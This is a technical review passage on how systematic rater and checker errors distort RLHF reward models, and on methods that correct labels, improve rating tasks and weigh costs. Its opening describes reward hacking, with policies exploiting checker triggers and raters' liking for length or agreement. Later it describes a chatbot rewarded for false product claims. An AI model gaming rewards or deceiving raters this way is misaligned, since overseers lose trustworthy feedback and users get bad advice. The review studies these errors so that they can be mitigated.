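Some systematic errors remain after training but do not become more common. *Checking the Checkers*, the review of experiments with automatic checkers, calls an error exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. In one experiment on arithmetic problems, a checker wrongly accepted any response that contained the word "python". The policy ended with 0.6% of its answers correct, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the trigger was instead a response that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy never adopted it.

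The damage depended on the trigger's initial frequency multiplied by the extra reward it brought. Shapira and colleagues' formula for weak optimisation has nearly the same structure, multiplying p(1 − p) by the reward gap. Both results mean a rare error may stay rare if the starting model almost never produces the trigger or if the trigger adds little reward.

Random errors did much less harm. When researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, one model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But a different model collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed. Accuracy was still a rough guide to the outcome. In one study, training with AI judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

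This evidence concerns programs and AI judges, and 44 of the 46 training studies in the review used a model from the Qwen family. Applying it to human labels requires knowing which of the raters' errors a policy could trigger. A policy can easily write longer answers, sound more confident or agree with the user, so it can exploit raters' preferences for these features. Errors caused by a rater's tiredness, or by a response appearing on the left or right of the screen, add noise to the reward, but the policy can't exploit them because it doesn't control their causes.

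The error from raters with outdated first-aid beliefs is an intermediate case. A policy can't make users ask about nosebleeds, so it can't spread the error to other topics. But when a user asks, it can give the outdated advice that most raters preferred. With a reward gap of 0.85 and η = 10, a starting model that gives the outdated advice 20% of the time would give it more than 99% of the time after training.

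## Whether a model of the rater can correct the labels

A developer who knew that raters held an outdated belief about nosebleeds could correct for it when training the reward model. The developer would keep the labels, model how raters arrived at them, and infer the reward they would have expressed without the error. Every such model rests on an assumption about the raters that the labels alone often can't confirm.

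### Weighting raters by reliability

The least ambitious model assumes only that some raters are more accurate than others. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each rater's accuracy without knowing the correct answers. In its simplest form, the developer takes the majority vote as a provisional answer and measures how often each rater matches it. The developer then gives better-matching raters more weight in a new vote, and repeats this until the answers settle. If raters err independently, the right weight for a rater with accuracy p is

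weight = ln(p/(1 − p))

A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so a single 90% rater outvotes five 60% raters.

If raters make errors independently, we can also calculate each rater's accuracy from how often they agree. Suppose raters A and B agree on 74% of pairs, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. Doubling each rate and subtracting one gives 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Each of these is the product of two raters' skills, where a rater with accuracy p has skill 2p − 1. The square of A's skill is therefore 0.48 × 0.16/0.12 = 0.64, so A's skill is 0.8 and A's accuracy is 90%. The same steps give 80% for B and 60% for C.

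Chhan and colleagues do this for a whole panel with the Spectral Meta-Learner, a method from 2014. It computes how strongly each pair of raters' choices vary together and takes the weights v from the main eigenvector of that table. The corrected label is

label = sign(v₁f₁ + v₂f₂ + … + vₙfₙ)

where f is +1 if a rater chose the first option and −1 if the rater chose the second. The method assumes independent errors and a majority that shares one idea of good behaviour.

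The weighted vote was tested on 300 simulated panels of 7, 11 or 15 raters, most of whom were wrong on 15 to 40% of pairs. It was more accurate than the majority vote in about 90% of panels, usually by no more than four percentage points. The gain was largest when raters differed widely in accuracy. Every simulated rater labelled every pair, which rarely happens in public preference datasets.

### Why agreement can reward the wrong raters

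Suppose the longer response is better in 60% of pairs. Four raters always choose the longer response. A fifth reads both responses and picks the better one 90% of the time, regardless of which is longer.

| Rater | Actual accuracy | Match with the majority | Relative weight from the Spectral Meta-Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four | 60% | 100% | 1.00 |
| The careful rater | 90% | 58% | 0.21 |

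Both methods rank the careful rater last, and the weighted vote always picks the longer response. That vote is right 60% of the time, while the careful rater alone would have been right 90%. Repeating the Dawid–Skene steps doesn't help, because the four raters match the provisional answers perfectly from the start.

Chhan and colleagues treat a similar pattern as useful information. In one simulation, 11 of 15 raters wanted a robot to run forward and the other four wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the two groups' weights fell on either side of roughly zero. With 150 raters, a clustering method could separate the groups and recover each one's labels with an error of about 1% or less. Researchers can therefore use the weights to detect a divided panel, but not to tell whether the smaller group has different values, is mistaken, or is the only group that read the responses.

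A developer can avoid the problem by measuring each rater's reliability on pairs with known answers. With 100 such pairs, the standard errors would be about three percentage points for the careful rater and five for each of the others, easily small enough to tell a rater who is right 90% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time.

### Flipping or softening suspect labels

A developer who has only one label per pair, and so can't compare raters on the same pair, can still compare each label with the pattern in all the others. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order. For every pair, they averaged the ten differences in score between the chosen and the rejected response, and called this average, μ, the preference strength. It was negative for about 25% of the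 labels, meaning the models on average scored the rejected response higher even though they had trained on the label.

Some of these labels look like plain mistakes. In one pair, which answered a question about how to study for a test efficiently, one response was a paragraph of advice and the other was only "That's a tough one." The label favoured the second, and μ was −5.86. On held-out data, GPT-4's choice matched 95.6% of the 500 labels with the highest μ, 54.4% of those with μ near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest μ.

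Their correction changes the training loss to

loss = −(1 − α) log P(chosen over rejected) − α log P(rejected over chosen)

At α = 0 this is the ordinary loss, and at α = 1 the label is reversed. Values in between soften the label. At α = 0.2, for example, the best-fitting reward difference is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, no matter how certain the original label looked.

A reward model trained only on the lowest 20% of labels did worse than guessing on held-out pairs, and flipping those labels made it about as accurate as one trained on ordinary data. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the labels were wrong. But they had selected those labels for contradicting the general pattern, and the original held-out labels came from the same source, so training on the exceptions would produce below-chance accuracy even if every exception were correct. The agreement with GPT-4 is better evidence,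 although GPT-4 may share some of the raters' biases.

In a later paper, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), mostly the same team replaced each label with a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−μ)). This lowers the label for the study question from 100% to 0.3%. GPT-4-turbo compared the resulting policy with one from ordinary RLHF on 100 harmful prompts and 100 requests for help. The new policy won 69 comparisons and lost 7 on the harmful prompts, but won only 24 and lost 16 on the requests for help, with the rest tied. It also won 55.3% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult open-ended questions, where its answers were 14% longer. AI judges tend to favour longer answers, so some of the gain on Arena-Hard may not reflect better quality.

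With the new target, the loss is lowest when the reward difference equals μ, so the final reward model learns to reproduce the average of the first ten. Averaging can reduce errors that only some of those models make, but it can't remove an error they all learned.

In the first-aid example, suppose the ten models learn the raters' mistake and the developer flips every label that contradicts them. The labels then match the majority vote of a very large panel. Overall accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, but every label on first aid is now wrong.

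*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* uses a filter that drops such labels instead. This has the same weakness, because on first aid the filter would drop the minority of labels that are correct.

### Letting rationality vary with the choice

Instead of looking for labels that break the pattern, a developer can look for choices that resemble known human errors. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this through the rationality parameter β, which is usually the same for every label. A language model reads the prompt, both responses and the recorded choice, and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. The label then gets its own value,

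β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls.

One of their examples is the Linda problem. People read about a woman who campaigned against discrimination as a student, then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If 75% of raters prefer a response that makes this error, ordinary training scores it 1.10 higher than the correct response. If D is 0.9 for labels that favor the error and 0.1 for labels that favor the correct response, with θ = 0.5 and k = 10, their β values are 0.018 and 0.982 respectively. The loss is then lowest when the correct response scores about 3.6 higher.

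The researchers tested this on multiple-choice questions designed to provoke 29 kinds of bias, using simulated labels that favoured the biased answer 75% of the time.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% |
| Trained with a fixed β of 1 | 1.8% |
| Trained with β varying by label | 67.6% |

The method reached 53.5% even when biased labels outnumbered correct ones five to one. It did not significantly change performance on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

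Nearly all of this depends on how accurately the language model detects the bias. For the 21 kinds of bias on which it was over 85% accurate, the method raised the share of correct answers by more than 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four on which it was less than 55% accurate, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues also used 20 annotated examples of each bias to find where the detector's scores tended to point the wrong way, and reversed them there. The main comparisons are with fixed and random values of β, so they don't show how much the simulated human labels added to the detector alone. A preference for length or confidence would be harder to detect than the Linda error, because a longer answer is often better.

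### Modelling what the rater believes

A still more ambitious approach interprets a mistaken label instead of weakening it. If a rater praises unsafe code because they think it is safe, the label is good evidence that the rater values safe code. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, formalise this idea. The model by Lang and colleagues needed the rater's probability for every possible course of events. Here a rater's belief is only a list of features and how strongly each seems to be present:

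true value = sum over features of (actual strength × reward for the feature)

rater's value = sum over features of (believed strength × reward for the feature)

The developer knows the rater's values and both sets of strengths, solves the second equation for the rewards, and substitutes them into the first. This model fits a hurried rater better than the earlier one, because a rater who skipped the last paragraph can have the wrong list.

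In one of their examples, the features of a block of code are vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. Suppose a rater gives a valid block a value of 4 without noticing that it contains a vulnerability. If the rater never notices a vulnerability in any block, any reward for vulnerabilities, even a positive one, fits the feedback equally well. The same kind of ambiguity arose when different events produced the same log.

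Suppose there is a second valid block with a value of −6, and the rater does notice its vulnerability. The reward for a vulnerability must then be −10, so the first block's true value is also −6. The developer can now value the first block correctly, even though the rater still misjudges it. More generally, the developer can recover the true values if the rater's beliefs about the labelled examples are varied enough to reconstruct every combination of features that can occur.

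Correcting the labels is difficult because the developer must know what raters believe. Lang and Forré show that the developer's model needn't match the rater's features exactly, as long as it can represent everything the rater's model can. They propose building such a model from the internal features of a large AI model. A more flexible model is safer, but it leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, so it may need more varied feedback. The paper is theoretical, and its main results assume that raters report numerical values, though an appendix treats choices. It does not show that a developer could recover real raters' beliefs about long responses.

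### How wrong the model can be

No model of a rater will be exactly right. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) examine how much such errors matter when a program infers a reward from people's actions. Their results concern demonstrations, such as steering a spacecraft, but the same question applies to comparisons.

Their first theorem shows that a small error in the model of the person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any dataset of continuous actions and any assumed model of the person, there is a possible true model that differs from the assumed one by as little as you like in every situation and makes each recorded action the person's most likely one. Yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions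 in the dataset, as if someone favoured a throttle setting of 0.731 but not 0.730 or 0.732. Hong and colleagues think real people are unlikely to behave like this.

Their second theorem rules out such behaviour by requiring the probability of each action to change smoothly with the reward, with a single peak. For example, raising the reward for chocolate must never make someone who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. Then

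expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

where c measures how sharply the peak curves. Halving the error in the model halves the bound. If c is close to zero the bound is too loose to be useful, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which the requirement fails.

They also collected flights from ten people playing a lunar landing game, where the unknown reward was the position of the landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. As the researchers moved the assumed model from a near-perfect pilot towards one that imitated these players, the inferred position became steadily more accurate. This is encouraging, but every change they tested brought the model directly closer to the right one. A developer who guesses at the raters' biases might make the model less accurate instead.

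A rough correction for rater bias can help but still leave a problem. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good responses 65% of the time, which adds 0.62 to the longer response's score. At η = 10, training multiplies the odds of the longer response relative to the shorter one by nearly 500. If the developer estimates the bias at 0.50 and subtracts it, training multiplies the odds by only about 3.3. If the developer subtracts an estimate of 1.00, training divides the odds by about 45.

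### What choices alone can't separate

The developer in that example has to know that the two responses are equally good, because the labels alone can't show it. The raters might value length at 0.62 and make no systematic error, be indifferent to length and have a bias of 0.62 toward it, or dislike length by 1.00 and have a bias of 1.62 toward it. All three possibilities predict the same 65%, so more labels of the same kind would not distinguish them.

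Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made the general argument in 2018, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward and a planner, the process that turns the reward into actions. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. The same behaviour could come from a rational person with one reward or a perfectly anti-rational person with the opposite reward. In the Bradley–Terry formula, reversing the sign of every reward and changing β from 1 to −1 leaves every prediction unchanged.

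Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of people's behaviour favours the wrong explanations. A sensible account has to describe both what people want and how they go wrong, which is enough to work out how they behave. The shortest description of their behaviour is therefore at most slightly longer than the sensible account. One short step, such as declaring that people want to do exactly what they do, turns that description into a degenerate explanation. The degenerate explanation is therefore about as simple as the sensible one, and probably simpler.

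The usual reply is that a developer can combine behavioural data with assumptions about the raters. If we assume that raters who understand both responses choose the better one more often than the worse one, we can rule out the anti-rational account. Extra data can help distinguish the remaining accounts. For example, if the same raters choose the longer response only 50% of the time after someone has pointed out every error in both, a developer can attribute the earlier rate of 62% to a mistake.

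Hong and colleagues describe two attempts at this. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations on many similar tasks, and concluded that this was difficult without prior knowledge. In 2021, Chan and colleagues found that when the type of irrationality is known, an irrational person's behaviour can reveal more about the reward than an optimal person's.

These replies don't refute the theorem. The assumption that better-informed choices are closer to what people want is reasonable, but it comes from outside the labels, as Armstrong and Mindermann say it must. Their argument counts most against methods that are said to need no such assumption. For instance, flipping labels that break the pattern assumes that the pattern reflects what the rater prefers.

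### What a slow choice reveals

Response times are an attractive source of extra data because developers can record them at almost no cost. Psychologists often describe quick decisions with the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold for one option. The evidence builds faster when one option is clearly better. With a fixed threshold, the choice probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and the average decision time also depends on the reward difference.

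| Reward difference | Share choosing the better response | Decision time, compared with a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 88% | 76% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 48% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 25% |

The size of a large difference is hard to estimate from choices alone. Twenty raters would be unanimous about 70% of the time at a difference of 4 and almost always at 8, but they would take about half as long to choose at 8. Response times can also help distinguish a rater's caution from the strength of the preference. Suppose two raters each choose A 88% of the time, but one takes four times as long. In the model, the slower rater needs twice as much evidence before choosing and accumulates evidence for A half as fast.

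Shen Li and colleagues used this model in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024). They found that adding response times to choices improved estimates mainly where preferences were strong, and sped up learning in simulations based on three datasets of human decisions. In *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025), Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis proved that for simple linear rewards, the error from choices alone can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards, while adding response times makes the growth polynomial. Their experiments used preferences between images.

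Long responses are harder because most of the recorded time goes on reading, which a developer would have to estimate and subtract. The remaining time may be informative, since de Langis and colleagues found that raters who disagreed had read slightly more slowly. Horter and colleagues describe a 2024 approach by Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan that uses signals such as clicks and time spent to identify difficult comparisons, then lowers β on them. Horter and colleagues object that it treats all choices on a difficult comparison alike, even those of raters who avoided the error, and that its tests did not measure whether it reduced cognitive bias.

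The larger problem is that shortcuts are fast, and the drift-diffusion model treats fast choices as strong preferences. If a rater picks the longer answer at a glance, they might take half as long as they would on a tie, and the model would infer a reward difference of almost 4. A rater who spends five minutes checking the claims would seem nearly indifferent. Comparing each rater with their own usual pace would remove differences in speed between people, but the same person's quick guesses would still count as stronger preferences than their careful judgments.

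## Whether changing the rating task gives better labels

A developer who can't tell whether a rater chose quickly out of confidence or carelessness could change the rating task. Raters could judge shorter pieces of text, get help checking facts, or learn what a response led to before they score it. Each change costs money, which is well spent only if the reward model or the policy improves, but most studies measure only the effect on the labels.

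### Smaller judgements

*DxHF* (2025) describes an interface that breaks two long responses into separate claims and uses highlighting to help raters compare them. In the earlier tax example, the two answers contained 24 claims in total, one of them false, and the rater had time to check two. Suppose nine claims appear in both answers, accounting for 18 of the 24. The rater can skip those and choose from the remaining six. If the false claim is one of the six, the rater will find it about 33% of the time instead of 8%.

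Raters can also mark the passages they like or dislike. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), a language model rewrote each disliked passage, and every rewrite gave a new training pair. Marking passages took raters 455 seconds per comparison, 9% longer than the 419 seconds for a plain choice, and produced an average of 10.4 training pairs instead of one. But those pairs all depend on one rater's judgment, so they are less useful than votes from ten raters. If the rater wrongly dislikes a safety warning, the extra pair trains the reward model to make the same mistake.

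*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) used a separate reward model for each type of feedback, so developers could later change how much each type counted. Raters took about six minutes to give this feedback on a long answer, the same as for an overall preference.

More detailed ratings don't always improve a reward model. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (2024), a study of generated images, a reward model built from detailed ratings predicted held-out preferences no better than one trained on simple choices. The held-out labels were also simple choices, which may have favoured the second model. But when people compared the images the two models selected, they showed no clear preference.

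### More time

Giving raters more time is the simplest remedy for overload, but there is little direct evidence that it works. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied people correcting annotations suggested by an AI. Time spent on the task had almost no correlation with accuracy, but after adjusting for other factors, more time was associated with higher accuracy. Slower people fixed more of the AI's mistakes but also changed more annotations that were already right. Participants chose their own pace, so the association may only mean that careful people work slowly.

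Time can't replace knowledge. When spotting the AI's error required an understanding of the annotation rules, accuracy fell to 31%.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, found the same at OpenAI with much longer reviews. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience spent about 50 minutes on each program. They could run the code and consult manuals, but still caught far fewer planted bugs than language models did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this first to short reviews, then to gaps in the contractors' knowledge, then to the difficulty of the bugs.

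### Critiques from a language model

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), relies partly on AI to help people supervise systems more capable than themselves. McAleese and colleagues tested one form of this help with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 they trained to point out problems in code.

Contractors who started their reviews from CriticGPT's comments, which they could edit or delete, wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. They also reported more bugs that were trivial or imaginary, though fewer than CriticGPT did by itself.

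The researchers then ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training responses that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, another person reviewed the response with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" responses.

The comparison doesn't show how much the critiques improved the raters' judgement. CriticGPT may have flagged responses that were worse to begin with, and it may have persuaded some raters of problems that weren't there. A better test would have all the raters judge the same flagged responses, show the critiques to a random half of them, and compare both halves' ratings with a reference judgement.

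Because of the cost, McAleese and colleagues didn't train a policy on the assisted labels. They assume that catching more bugs leads to a better policy, but warn that critics could introduce their own consistent biases. In that case, labels could become more accurate on average while the remaining errors become easier for a policy to exploit.

### Evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested which parts of an AI's help are useful. Raters judged whether single sentences from responses by Google's Gemini were accurate, and the researchers checked their verdicts against labels from high-quality raters. The AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, and an unaided rater on 75.1%. The researchers therefore relied on people only for the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident. The AI was right on 60.5% of those.

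They compared nine kinds of help with no help, using separate groups of about 72 raters. Only showing raters search results and quoted evidence, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, significantly improved overall accuracy on those 280 sentences. Raters given this help were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for unaided raters.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
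|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly below 61.5% |

Showing raters the verdict helped most when it was right, but they also followed it when it was wrong, and overall accuracy didn't significantly improve. Showing them only the evidence helped when the verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

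The four-point gain is modest support for the treatment, because the best of nine treatments can look good by chance (p = 0.023). In a follow-up, 264 raters used the evidence, and combining their majority votes with the AI's confident verdicts gave 91.3% accuracy on the full set. The same combination with unaided raters gave 89.3%, but those raters had worked in the first round, before the pool had much practice.

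Practice seems to improve accuracy a good deal. In a later round, with about 471 raters per condition, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing raters evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Weaker raters may have left the pool between rounds, so practice may not explain the whole rise.

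Jain and colleagues measured labels for single sentences but didn't train a reward model on them. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the same raters labelled three similar sets of pairs, with a different amount of help for each, and the researchers measured how much training on each set improved a reward model.

| What raters had | Gain in the reward model's score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and both responses | 0.4 points |
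| Also a description of the task, the qualities to look for and guidelines | 1.1 points |
| The full procedure, with a search engine and language models | 3.2 points |

The three sets differed by up to 0.6 points before the test, so the gap between the first two rows could come from the data. The third gain is too large to explain that way. It is the clearest evidence here that a better labeling process can produce a better reward model. But the raters could consult advanced language models, so some of the gain may come from those models' opinions rather than from better human judgment.

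### Ratings after the outcome

Searching won't help a rater when the right rating depends on what happens later. A shopper who wants a television with 8K resolution may be pleased when a chatbot says that a model has it, then disappointed when the television arrives without it. If the shopper rates the chat as soon as it ends, the rating rewards the false claim.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed simulating the outcome before the evaluator rates the chat. A language model simulates what the shopper buys and whether it meets the requirement. The chatbot can't improve the product's actual features in the simulation by lying about them.

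The training labels came from a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, which acted as the evaluator and simulated the outcomes. The training data had 10,000 comparisons for each of three tasks: shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing a course. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the advice fell, but both rose when the ratings came after the outcome.

Liang and colleagues then tested two shopping chatbots on 200 people. The researchers scored a purchase −1 if it missed the shopper's requirement and up to 1 if it was the cheapest suitable option. Buying nothing scored 0.

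| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

People liked the chatbots equally at first, so immediate ratings couldn't have shown which one gave better advice. The outcome changed people's ratings of the first chatbot by more than a point. The exact figures may depend on the ten shopping scenarios, for which the researchers generated the chatbots' answers in advance.

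This is strong evidence about the policies, which the researchers trained with DPO, a method that doesn't use a separate reward model. But no policy learned from people's own ratings after an outcome. Shopping outcomes are also easy to simulate. If a simulator wrongly predicted that tilting the head back stops a nosebleed, ratings given after the simulated outcome would reinforce that advice.

Raters may also lack information about the user. An explanation that suits a doctor can confuse a patient, and a rater who doesn't know which of them asked has to guess. The descriptions in *Skywork-Reward-V2* covered the task and the qualities an answer should have, so they don't show how much knowing more about the user would help.

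### Teaching raters the assumed rule

Raters who have all the facts can still answer a different question from the one the training formula assumes. Suppose one person buys a lottery ticket and wins, while another sensibly buys none. A rater would prefer the first person's behavior if judging results, but the second's if judging decisions. This difference matters much more for AI agents that act over many steps than for single replies.

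Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to get raters to judge by one rule or the other. Participants learned a simple driving game in which they lost a point for each move, gained a point for each coin and gained 50 for reaching the goal. They then compared short routes. Under the results rule, the better route is the one that collects more points, while under the decisions rule it is the one that strays less from the best possible play.

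| Change to the task | People per group | Effect on choices | Effect on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing each route's score under the rule | 39 to 43 | Closer to both rules | Better for both |
| Teaching the rule in the same game | 10 | Closer to both rules | Better for decisions, worse for results |
| Teaching the rule in one game and rating another | 10 | Closer to the results rule only | Better for both |
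| Rewording the question | 9 | Slightly closer to both, significant only for results | Better for both |

The researchers compared curves to see which learned reward led to near-optimal play more often, and counted that one as better. The first change isn't practical outside a laboratory because it requires knowing the true reward.

The labels and the learned reward didn't always improve together. Teaching the results rule in the same game moved choices towards that rule but made the reward worse, perhaps because more than one reward can explain such choices. Teaching the decisions rule in one game didn't change choices in the next, but the reward improved. With ten people per group, either result could be due to chance, but a developer who measured only the labels would have misjudged both changes.

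Participants who learned the harder decisions rule and then a new game also reported more trouble concentrating, so training can add to the overload it is meant to relieve. Wording can have unintended effects too. In a version of the game with random outcomes, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to focus people on a route's expected result, but it significantly moved their choices towards the decisions rule.

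### Planting the designer's own bias

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they change how people express their preferences, not what people want. They had set the true reward themselves, so they could check the learned reward against it. No such check exists for a question like how a chatbot should discuss abortion, and training raters could simply teach them the designer's opinion.

Suppose 60% of the public wants a chatbot to answer a certain political question and 40% wants it to decline. The designers want an answer, and train raters until 95% of their labels agree. The labels then no longer show that the public is divided. Coyne sees testing raters against the designers' labels as a sign that the raters are only extending the designers' judgement. He adds that the wording of the task can bias it in the same way, since "Which best fits company policy?" and "Do you think most people would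 find this offensive?" ask for different judgements.

AI help carries a similar risk, because a critic model trained on raters' scores can pass their shared preferences on to the next group of raters. Showing raters evidence without a verdict gives them more room to disagree, although whoever builds the tool that finds the evidence still influences what they see.

No wording is entirely neutral, however. If the designer leaves "helpful" undefined, each rater uses their own definition. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite research in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training an AI. A developer can at least measure the influence of an aid by giving a random group of raters the task without it. An independent reference can then show which group is more accurate on factual questions, but on questions of value the comparison shows only how much the aid changed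 people's ratings.

### Checks during rating

Developers can also build checks into the rating task. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating items in later sessions, rewording equivalent items and randomising presentation order. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add records of time on task, breaks and workload, which preference datasets usually lack.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
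|---|---|---|
| Repeated pairs | Answers with no stable preference behind them | A rater who always picks the longer response |
| Reworded pairs | Choices that depend on wording | A rater who always reads "helpful" as "friendly" |
| Swapped order | A habit of choosing the left or right response | Any habit unrelated to position |
| Time and workload records | Choices that change late in a shift | A bias that is present all day |
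| Expert audit of a small sample | Mistakes that most raters share | Mistakes that the experts share |

Only the audit compares labels with an outside standard. These are proposals so far, and neither group has shown that acting on the results improves a reward model.

### Ten thousand quick labels or two thousand careful ones

*AlpacaFarm* (2023) paid 25 cents per comparison, estimating that each would usually take no more than a minute. *Peering Through Preferences* paid about 17 cents per judgement, or $1,000 for 2,000 comparisons and 4,000 single ratings. At *AlpacaFarm*'s rate of $15 an hour, a five-minute comparison costs $1.25. At that rate, $2,500 buys 10,000 one-minute comparisons, 2,000 five-minute comparisons, or 200 reviews as long as those by OpenAI's contractors, which took about 50 minutes each.

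Suppose the pairs fall into 1,000 equally common kinds, and the reward model ranks each kind by the majority of its labels, with ties split evenly. Each kind gets either ten quick labels or two careful ones. In the first case, all errors are random, and quick raters are right 70% of the time and careful raters 90%. In the second case, quick raters are right 80% of the time on 800 kinds but only 30% on the other 200, where they share a mistake. Careful raters are right 80% of the time on every kind.

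| Kinds that the reward model ranks correctly | 10,000 quick labels | 2,000 careful labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | 90.1% | 90.0% |
| Systematic error, all kinds | 80.4% | 80.0% |
| Systematic error, the 200 affected kinds | 9.9% | 80.0% |

If errors are random, spending five times as long on each label is worthwhile only if it raises accuracy from 70% to at least 90%. That gain of at least 20 points is far larger than the four points Jain and colleagues gained from showing evidence.

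With systematic error, the two plans rank about the same share of all kinds correctly, but they differ greatly on the affected kinds. When the budget is doubled, they also differ overall. The quick labels still rank about 80% of all kinds correctly, but only 3.3% of the affected ones, while the careful labels rank 89.6% correctly in both cases. The careful labels have this advantage only if the extra time removes the shared mistake.

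Simulations support spending on more labels rather than cleaner ones when errors are random. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from the error-free ones, and the reward still followed the predicted curve, though slightly less closely. The paper suggests that when labels are noisy, more of them are needed before the pattern becomes clear. Luo and colleagues found that cleaner labels reduced regret, but they compared datasets of the same size, so they did not account for the extra cost of careful labeling.

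The effect of label errors also depends on the training method. With 40,000 simulated labels, Sun and colleagues found that Bradley–Terry reward models did better than a classification method when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but lost more accuracy than it did as errors increased. Random errors may also do more harm when the reward model is used to pick the best of many responses. In *AlpacaFarm*'s simulations, best-of-N results kept improving as N grew when the reward model's training labels had no added noise.

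A developer could also spend the money on getting several labels for each item. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) compares labelling 12,000 items once with labelling 4,000 items three times. If labellers share a mistake, as in the first-aid example, repeated labels would reinforce it.

A mixed plan does better in the systematic example. The developer spends $1,750 on 7,000 quick labels and $250 on a careful audit of 200 random pairs, about 40 of which belong to the affected kinds. If the audit is accurate, the developer will find that the quick labels on those 40 pairs are right about 30% of the time, with a standard error of seven points, and can tell that most raters are wrong about them. The developer then spends the remaining $500 on two careful labels for each affected kind, to replace the quick ones.

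This plan ranks about 93% of pairs of all kinds correctly, compared with 80% for either simple plan. It works only if the auditors know what the quick raters missed and the developer sorts the audited pairs by the right feature.
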